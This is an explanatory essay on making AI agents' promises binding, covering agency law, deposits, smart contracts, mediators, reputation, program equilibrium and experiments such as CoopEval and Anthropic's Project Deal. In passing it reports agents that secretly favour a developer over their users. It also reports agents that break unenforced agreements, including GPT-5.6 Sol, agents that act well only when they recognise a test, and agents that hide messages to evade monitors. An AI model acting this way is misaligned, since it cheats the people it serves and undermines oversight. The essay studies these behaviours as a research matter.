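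An operator would find some of these measures hard to use. Preferences are fairly easy to estimate from observed payoffs, but capability is harder because the operator has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved. This may require watching them act both separately and together. The theory also assumes that each agent has exactly one principal.

### Agents that serve more than one principal

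Many commercial agents may not meet that assumption. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "double agents", which appear to serve their users while favouring a hidden "shadow principal". This might be the agent's developer, the platform it runs on or an advertiser. Kolt notes that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited but growing. He adds that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents don't show the single-minded loyalty the law requires of a human agent.

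Suppose two sellers offer company B identical machine-hours, one for $5 and the other for $6. The more expensive seller also pays the developer of B's agent a $2 commission. If the agent values a dollar for its developer more than half as much as a dollar for company B, it buys the more expensive hour. Company B loses $1 and probably never notices, because it has received a working machine-hour for well below the $10 it is worth.

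Divided loyalty also weakens a company's protection against bad contracts, because the agent holds the veto. If the proposer can reward the agent's developer, the agent may accept a contract that leaves its company worse off than no deal, and the contract may also be inefficient.

Kolt discusses remedies from the law of agency, such as requiring agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and to keep users' information confidential. Another proposal would presume that an agent is disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user. Kolt concedes that implementing such duties in software is in a sense the alignment problem itself. If agents that take no commissions are available, disclosure would at least let company B ask for one.

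Stocker and Lehr think disclosure solves only part of the problem, and they call for measurements that can detect divided loyalty. A simple test would show an agent the same two offers many times while changing which seller pays the commission. If the agent's choices follow the commission, it isn't loyal. But the result holds only for the version tested. A company that rents its agent usually has little power to modify it, while the developer can change it at any time. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the developer holds the residual rights, so it decides how the agent behaves in situations its agreement with the user doesn't cover.

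## What makes an agent's promise binding

Suppose agent A could gain 10 for its company by breaking a promise, and B has an even chance of being able to prove it. A penalty of 20 would cost A's company 10 on average, just enough to cancel the gain. A penalty of 15 would cost it only 7.50, so A would do better by breaking the promise. In general, a promise holds if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking it.

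The penalty is everything the breaker loses if caught, including any gain it has to give back.

Now suppose A trades from an account containing 12, and nobody else is liable for its debts. The contract can set a penalty of 20 or 2,000, but nobody can collect more than 12. Breaking the promise gains A 10 and costs it 6 on average, so A profits on average by breaking it. A penalty of 12 would deter A only if the chance of detection were at least 10/12, or about 83%.

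One remedy is to make the principal liable. If A's company has 500 in the bank and must pay for A's breaches, B can collect the full 20 and the promise is binding. But a company that expects to break promises can set up a subsidiary that owns only the agent and the 12.

A deposit avoids this problem, because A's company hands over the 20 before the deal starts and gets it back if A performs. But deposits tie up money, and a company with a hundred such deals open at once would need 2,000. The parties can reduce the deposit by dividing the deal into steps. If A can gain only 1 before B notices and stops, a deposit of 2 is enough.

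An insurance policy that pays B 20 protects B, but if it covers the whole loss, A no longer risks even its own 12. The insurer therefore has to make A bear some of the loss. For example, it could make A pay the first 12 of any claim and inspect A's records often enough to raise the chance of detection to 5/6. Breaking the promise would then cost A 10 on average. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that insurers could learn how reliable an agent is from how often its human overseers reject its actions.

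### Courts

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so it cannot be liable or enter agreements in its own right. But it can make contracts for its user. In the United States, this rule comes mainly from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that New York is the exception. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

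According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), for a contract made by an electronic agent to be valid, federal law also requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind, and courts have some freedom to decide when it is.

The difficult cases arise when an agent goes beyond what its principal wanted. In a hypothetical from Stanford Law School, an agent fills a gap in its instructions by committing its user to pay for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea. The model law lets users reverse some mistaken transactions, but not all. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a principal is liable for a human agent's actions only if it authorised them or appeared to. They doubt that this rule will be easy to apply to an AI agent told only to make $1 million. They add that the law seldom holds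 people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent.

Courts therefore face a trade-off. B can't rely on A's promises if A's company can disown any deal it dislikes, but a company that can never disown a deal has to pay for errors it had no way to stop. A's company could avoid some disputes by publishing a limit on what A can commit it to, such as 50 per deal, so that B knows which promises to trust.

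The law is less settled elsewhere. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* reports that Indian law recognises electronic contracts, but its agency statute seems to allow only natural persons to be agents. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), the common law also treats agency as a relationship between two persons, one of whom acts under the other's control. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate.

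Even clear law does little to enforce small deals. If a lawsuit costs 50, company B won't sue to recover 20, so agent A can break its promise without legal consequences.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

A self-executing contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that holds the parties' money and pays it out when a stated condition is met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can check the program before relying on it, and that agents could use today's technology much as people do.

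Such a contract solves the problem of collection because it already holds the money, but it still relies on outside reports to detect a breach. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement whose terms depend on how a building looks. A contract about the cluster is easier, since the operator's log is already digital, but agents then have a reason to falsify the log. If A has a deposit of 20 at stake, it would pay up to 20 for a false entry.

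The program will also enforce mistaken judgements. Suppose the log wrongly records an honest agent as having broken 5% of its deals. If the agent forfeits a deposit of 20 each time, its company loses an average of 1 per deal, so it will turn down any deal that would gain it less than 1. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it also makes these errors more expensive.

Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks" for some errors. Two users could agree to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent had manipulated the other into ignoring its instructions. But sellers could then no longer be sure a sale is final, and users who expect a rollback may supervise their agents less carefully. Chan and colleagues are also wary of building a commitment into the agent, because its user could escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

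### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party to which players may hand their decision, and which acts by a rule known in advance. The cluster's operator could offer a scheduler with the following rule. If both companies hand over their queues, the scheduler holds both back. If only one does, the scheduler floods on that company's behalf. The payoffs become:

| | B hands over | B holds back | B floods |
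|---|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| **A holds back** | −3, 0 | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A floods** | −2, −2 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Agent A does at least as well by handing its queue to the scheduler as by flooding, whatever B does, and does better if B hands over too. Both agents handing over is therefore an equilibrium. Both flooding is still an equilibrium, but an agent risks nothing by trying the scheduler. An agent that has handed over its queue can no longer flood, so no company has to prove a breach or pay a fine.

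A mediator can make a promise binding only if it controls the promised action. If agent A can submit jobs by another route, it can hand its queue to the mediator and still flood the system. A mediator also can't help much with a promise to deliver goods next month unless it holds the goods.

Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* uses "mediator" more broadly, for anyone who steers companies' choice of which agents to deploy. In one example, two companies choose between free-form and structured messages for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises to pay 8 to any company that chooses free-form when the other doesn't. Free-form is then better for each company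 whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

That trick works only if the companies believe the mediator would pay, so the mediator's own promise has to be binding. Madmon and Tennenholtz also concede that mediation can discourage experimentation and leave some companies worse off than before.

### Repeated dealing and reputation

Companies that expect to meet again can punish each other without outside help. Suppose both agents hold back every day until one floods, and both flood from then on. Flooding gains A's company 1 today but costs it 1 on each later day, when it gets −2 instead of −1. If there is always a chance d of another day, the expected loss is

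d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d).

This is at least 1 if d is at least 1/2. If B notices a flood only half the time, d has to be at least 2/3. If both agents know which day will be the last, the arrangement fails. Nothing stops them from flooding on the last day, so they have nothing to lose by flooding the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Reputation lets companies that A hasn't dealt with yet punish it too. To do this, they need a record of what A did and a way to recognise A. The most that A can lose from a bad record is the cost of replacing A with a new agent that has a clean record. If A's company can launch such an agent for 1, the threat of a ruined reputation won't prevent a breach worth 10. Other companies can protect themselves by offering newcomers only small deals, but this also holds back honest newcomers.

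Hadfield and Koh cite models in which erasing some records of agents' past behavior makes cooperation more robust. They ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be blacklisted forever, and they warn that agents may be able to falsify or delete their records.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested how well agents can police each other without a court. They used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Players often need each other's support to advance, so they negotiate before every turn. Then everyone moves at once, and the rules let players break their word.

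The researchers let pairs of agents that had learned to play without communicating make agreements about the next turn. Under one protocol, two agents could agree not to attack each other. Under another, each agent could propose exact moves for both sides, and a deal took effect if both chose the same proposal. The agents judged a possible deal by simulating what might happen with and without it, and looked for deals that benefited both sides. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to about 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't.

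The researchers then allowed agents to break agreements. The more sophisticated cheats assumed their partner would keep the deal and picked their own best move on that assumption. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Some honest agents refused to make any more deals with a cheat, which greatly reduced and sometimes eliminated the cheat's advantage. Others also attacked the cheat for the rest of the game, giving as much weight to lowering its chance of winning as to raising their own. When most players did this, cheats won less often than honest agents.

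Finally, the researchers tuned a cheating agent to play against six such punishers. It learned to wait until a breach would gain it a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the punishers. It typically cheated about four-fifths of the way through the game, when little time was left to punish it. Sanctions therefore removed nearly all of the gain from cheating, but not the part that depended on the game ending.

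Punishing others also hurt the punishers, so each had some reason to leave it to the others. Kramár and colleagues found that the arrangement was only close to an equilibrium, and suggested that repeated games, reputations or courts might stabilise it.

These results come from older agents. They chose among fixed forms of agreement instead of negotiating in ordinary language, and their basic strategies did not change during the experiments. But newer models also break deals that nobody enforces, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine test.

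### Programs that read each other

Agents can sometimes make a promise credible by showing how they will decide. Suppose each company submits a program to the cluster's operator, and each program can read the other before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both companies submit it, both hold back. If one company submits anything else, the other's program floods, and the deviating company gets at most −2 instead of −1. So neither gains by deviating, even though they play only once and nobody pays a fine.

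Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium and proved that, in other games too, such programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

Matching the exact text is fragile, however, because one extra space would make two programs differ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one company wrote the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions would defect against each other.

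*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced matching with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a statement S can also prove S itself.

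If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement would therefore be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. They can do this even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the logic it uses is sound. But it also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, even though it could gain more by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

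Proofs about large neural networks are difficult or impossible to find. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a method that needs no proof. Its program cooperates with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but each step has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts nine simulations on average. Against this program, a company that always floods gets −2 nine times out of ten and 0 once, for an average of −1.8, whereas it would get −1 by holding back.

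With three players, each simulation can start two more, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. The programs can then support almost every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs can't support all of those outcomes.

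Early attempts to use these ideas in practice went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) asked models whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, and the best model answered correctly about 88% of the time. But readable code didn't guarantee cooperation. In the paper's simulations of competition between programs written with different aims in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceptive programs could be as stable as a cooperative one.

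Glass wrote nine strategies in plain language instead of code and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide, for each pair, whether one would share a sum of 60 with the other or keep it. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, and the one that always kept the money came last. The scoring favoured cooperation, because a strategy gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. A language model can recognise two differently worded strategies as the same, which text matching can't do, but it may misread an honest strategy as an exploitative one.

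As with proving a price limit, the program an agent shows to others must also be the one that acts. The operator can guarantee this by running the programs itself. Even then, reading the program may reveal little if it is a neural network. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

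### Merging instead of promising

Two agents could also avoid the need for promises by merging. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AI systems might do this by combining their utility functions, numerical descriptions of what each wants. A joint successor that counted both companies' losses equally would hold back both queues, and there would be no second agent to break the deal.

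Agents that merge must still bargain over how much weight each side's goals receive. They must also hand over their resources, and whichever does so first takes a risk, which they could reduce by transferring a little at a time. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AI systems may not have explicit utility functions to combine. An agent designed to let people shut it down also can't easily merge with one that isn't.

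Agents that act for companies face a further obstacle, because the resources belong to the companies. Two such agents could do without a contract between themselves only if their companies signed a joint venture agreement.

### Proposals for new institutions

Courts, deposits and reputations work better if it is clear which agent broke a promise and who is responsible for that agent. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to people or companies, much as number plates link cars to their owners. Each running copy of an agent would have its own identifier, which could carry certificates stating, for example, what the agent may do without approval. To protect privacy, a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only in a dispute.

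The main objection to such a scheme is that it may give false assurance. Chan and colleagues describe a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite evidence that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Identifiers are also of little use until most parties recognise them, and a leak from the intermediary could expose the people behind the agents.

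Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to assign liability for an agent's actions. A government could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. The main objection is that owners would be liable for behaviour they couldn't foresee, which might deter them from using agents at all. The alternative is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are, so that people could sue them directly. Agents would then need assets that a court could seize, or they would be in the same position as the agent with 12. A minimum balance would help only if it grew with the size of the agent's deals.

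In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose explicit rules backed by monitoring while agents are at work. A "governance graph" would set out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty or a reward, and how to record and review the evidence. They argue that training can't guarantee what goals a capable model will have, so its environment should make obeying the rules the best choice whatever its goals are. This applies the enforcement condition to a whole system of agents.

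The main difficulty is detecting breaches. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can behave well when they recognise a test, and can hide messages to each other in ordinary text. The same abilities would help agents evade the monitors. If the chance of detecting a breach worth 10 to the agent fell from 50% to 5%, the penalty needed to deter it would rise from 20 to 200, which might be more than the agent or its principal could pay. The rules also have to bind whoever runs the monitors, which is hardest when that party is the strongest.

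## Experiments with language-model agents

The proofs about formal contracts assume that players work out their best strategies, which agents trained by reinforcement learning could approximate only with a lot of help. Language models have an initial advantage because they can read a contract and reason about it without training on the game. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts between language-model agents in the building game Minecraft. The agents could agree on a contract, and a judging procedure then decided whether they had kept it. The preliminary results favoured contracts, but studies with far stronger models have since superseded them.

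### How CoopEval worked

*CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, ICML 2026) was the first study to compare contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation on the same games and models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small model Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points. The instructions did not name the game and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, which made it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

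The agents played four social dilemmas:

| Game | Cooperative choice | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Giving up 1 so that the other gains 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Public goods (three players) | Paying 1 into a pool that grows by half before everyone shares it | 1.5 | 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Claiming $5, the highest amount allowed | 5 | 2 |
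| Trust game | Investing $4 more, or sharing the returns | 10 | 4 |

In the trust game, the first player has already put $1 into the second player's business and can add another $4. The business quadruples whatever it receives. The second player decides whether to share the returns equally or keep them, without knowing whether the first player added the $4.

Every match-up of models played each game three times under each arrangement, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In one arrangement, the same agents played repeated rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In two others, agents changed partners every round but could see records of past play. One showed only the current partner's recent actions, and the other also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. The remaining two arrangements were a mediator and a contract, both of which the agents designed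 themselves.

To make a contract, each agent first proposed a payment for every action. A positive number meant that whoever took the action would receive that amount from the others, and a negative number meant that it would pay them. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. It took effect only if everyone signed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent could propose that anyone who cooperates receives 2 from the other player:

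| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in all these games. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then the game with contracts of this kind has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the preferred outcome's payoffs. The same is true with a mediator and, if another round is likely enough, with repetition or the fuller kind of reputation record.

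The proof for contracts generalizes the payment of 2. Anyone who cooperates collects a fixed sum from each other player. If the sum is large enough, cooperating is always the better choice, and when everyone cooperates the payments cancel out. Each player proposes this contract, votes only for it, and signs it if it wins. If a different contract wins or somebody refuses to sign, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. A player that departs from the plan therefore gets the outcome it likes less.

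However, the theorem doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium, in which all the agents expect each other to reject every contract, so they reject every contract themselves and defect. The stronger guarantee for a single proposer did rule out inefficient equilibria, but the agents in *CoopEval* choose a contract by voting, so the experiment had to test whether they would choose a good one.

### How much the arrangements helped

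To combine the four games, Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a common scale, where 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, agents with contracts averaged 1.843 points, which is 0.843 on the scale. The table shows the averages over all four games, along with the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common:

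| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts achieved about 80% of the possible gains from full cooperation without requiring the agents to care about each other. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their choices, the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Agents almost never mentioned reducing inequality or following social norms. A model's stated reasons may not fully explain its choices, but these are the reasons we would expect if contracts work as the theory says.

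Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though they then had less to lose by defecting. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier for a model to use because they state exactly how the payoffs change, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's history implies. He also notes that the agents had no way to agree on how to judge a record. For example, if an agent defected against a known cheat, the others had to decide for themselves whether to hold the defection against that agent. A platform that relies on reputation may therefore need to publish a standard for judging conduct as well as the records.

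Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in newer models. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and responses, but they have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A contract may help by clearly defining some of the peers' obligations to each other.

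### What selection changes

Companies are likely to switch to whichever model earns them the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than average. Without any mechanism, this eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and average earnings fell to 0.021. With contracts, it eliminated models that handled contracts badly, and average earnings rose to 0.999.

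This result suggests that competition between models need not destroy cooperation where contracts are available. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not how the models behaved, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained an agent to exploit the contracts that other agents sign.

### Who gained from the contracts

The gains were unequal when all six models were equally common:

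| Model | Average score with contracts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 |

A score above 1 means a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Since contract payments add up to zero, this extra income can come only at other agents' expense.

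Most of Claude's shortfall came from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.846 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. In the other three games, it scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on the common scale. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts, but the public goods average has a margin of ±0.624, so a few lopsided contracts could explain the low score.

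Contracts can be very lopsided because the instructions set no limit on how many points can be transferred. An example in the published prompts awards 18 points for one action and deducts 3 for the other. In the public goods game, an agent that chose the second action while the other two chose the first would lose 21 points, although the game never awards more than 2. An operator could prevent such losses by capping transfers, but the cap would have to exceed what an agent could gain by defecting.

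After selection, Gemini without reasoning earned 0.999, down from 1.138, because few agents were left whose mistakes it could profit from. Claude's score rose to 0.798.

### The contracts that agents wrote

In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. In the trust game, which agents found harder, 83% of Claude's contracts made mutual cooperation stable, but only 50% to 67% of the other models' contracts did.

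One likely reason is the size of the payment needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so a payment of 2 for cooperating is enough. In the trust game, the second player gets 20 by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them, so the payment for cooperating has to be more than the 10 a player would earn from full cooperation.

The traveller's dilemma was difficult for a different reason. If both agents claim $5, either can gain $1 by claiming $4 instead, so an extra payment of $1 for claiming $5 is just enough to make it an equilibrium for both to claim $5. But if the other agent claims $4, claiming $3 earns $3 more than claiming $5, so it takes an extra payment of $3 to make $5 the best claim whatever the other agent does. Claude's contracts were likely to make the high claims an equilibrium but not to meet this stricter requirement.

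The voting stage made up for some of the poor drafting. Outside the trust game, between 70% and 90% of the time, at least one proposed contract won every agent's approval, and agents usually signed the winner. So a group needs only one agent that can write a good contract, as long as the others can recognise it.

The weaker models did not always play well. In some games, GPT-4o worked out that one action was always best and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also had trouble with a version of the stag hunt in which two hunters each get 5 if they cooperate. Qwen3-30B averaged 3.56 without any mechanism, 3.53 with contracts and 4.81 with a mediator. Contracts may only add confusion when a game already has a good equilibrium and the agents just need to choose it.

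### What CoopEval leaves out

*CoopEval* removes most of the difficulties of using contracts outside a laboratory. Its games have two to four actions, every agent knows everyone's payoffs, and the program observes every action and collects every payment. A contract consists of one number per action, so no agent has to discover what is causing the harm or interpret a vague clause. Players can also transfer points without any loss of value.

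Three runs of each match-up are enough for averages over many games, but not for firm conclusions about one model in one game. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the six. Tewolde adds that the ranking compares particular designs, so a better design for reputation or a worse one for contracts could change the order. He proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. Each card would state what a mechanism needs to work, what its designers have proved about it and how it has failed in tests.

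### A market with cheats in it

Contracts did much worse in a busier setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from every unit it consumed of the other two. The agents had no money, so they had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

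Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours, talk to them privately and make public announcements. It also had a record of how its past partners had behaved. The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four programs that always cheated after round 50, another four after round 100 and another eight after round 150. They then compared eight sets of rules by what the ordinary agents earned:

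| Rule added to communication | Average total per ordinary agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator can carry out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to neighbours and request new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator automatically fines or suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone can see a reputation score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Victims can take complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
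| Agents can pay 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 685 |

Agents that could sign contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 for agents that could only communicate. They proposed 4,817 contracts, but rejected 723 and let 725 expire without an answer. Of the 3,330 signed contracts that came due, the parties broke 708, or 21%. Some of those breaches may have come from the programs that always cheated.

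Ng and Shen blame the extra steps that each contract required and the agents' reluctance to risk a penalty. Agents that would have delivered anyway also gained little from signing. The penalty may have been part of the problem, because it was fixed at 6 points, twice the value of one unit. An agent could still gain from breaking a larger contract. For example, if it failed to deliver three units, it could trade them elsewhere for goods worth 9 points.

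The difference from *CoopEval* can be explained by how much reason the agents had to trust each other without contracts. *CoopEval*'s agents had none in its single-round games, but the market's agents kept meeting the same neighbours and remembered who had cheated. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents earned 318 with communication alone and 271 with contracts. Trust already supported most trades, so making contracts lost the agents more than it saved them. *CoopEval*'s agents also needed only one contract for the whole game, while the market's agents signed a new one for each deal. An operator could avoid much of this loss by offering standard terms that apply to every trade.

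Mediation was free and needed only one extra action. If both agents handed a trade to the mediator, it delivered both sides' goods, so neither could cheat. The adjudicator acted only after the harm was done. A victim paid 1 to complain and received 3 if it won, a net gain of 2 for a lost unit worth 3. Agents gained nothing by punishing a cheat directly, and each left it to the others.

The ranking is uncertain because Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once. In a second stage, they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market that had a mediator. The strongest of six versions lowered the ordinary agents' earnings by 13.3%, but the first version raised them by 14%. If changes of that size can go in either direction, the 7% gap between contracts and no added rule could easily be chance. The fall in the number of trades is much too large to dismiss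 as chance.

The strongest saboteurs mixed facts with claims that nobody could check. They mentioned a real trade and then alleged that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded other agents with tempting proposals. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between ordinary agents fell by 28.5% compared with the market with only simple cheats. The mediator still protected every trade that both sides gave it, but it couldn't make agents trade with partners they had come to distrust.

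### Trading for real owners

In these simulations, the researchers decided what each agent wanted. In Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents trade for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed the participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting the participants again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods in person. Project Deal was a good test of bargaining, but it was a poor test of enforcement because everyone knew who owned what and the traders were colleagues.

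Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one determined who got what. In two copies, everyone had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because the same people offered the same goods in each copy, Anthropic could compare the prices the two models obtained.

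Stronger agents got better terms. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. So an item should cost about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, which is about a quarter of the experiment's average price of $20. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

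The owners mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. In a group this small, a split that close to even doesn't show whether they could tell the difference.

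Someone whose agent sells a bicycle for $38 cannot tell that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic found the gap only because it had sold the same items several times in parallel. A company could test whether its agent bargains badly by having several models negotiate the same practice deals and comparing the prices.

### Unequal skill and unequal instructions

The cost of having a weaker agent varies by setting. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations than when both agents were equally capable. In Project Deal, buyers with weaker agents lost closer to 12% of the average price. The right to refuse a bad deal protects an owner only if the agent uses it. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

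People who bargain for themselves may fall behind too. *PieArena* (2026) compared more than 25,000 negotiations between agents with 167 sessions between people at an elite business school, and found that the leading agents performed at the level of MBA students. Training might help weaker agents catch up. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining environment in which five leading models played 15,000 negotiations. Developers can also use it to train models with downloadable weights, but the owners of stronger models could use the same kind of training.

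Better instructions may be a less reliable remedy. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold or what they paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

Other research suggests that instructions can matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. They found that principles from human negotiation still applied. The results may differ from Project Deal's because the competitors designed and refined their instructions to win, whereas Project Deal's participants mentioned their preferences in a short interview.

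Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the comparison with tighter controls. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and had an agent trade it for something better. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

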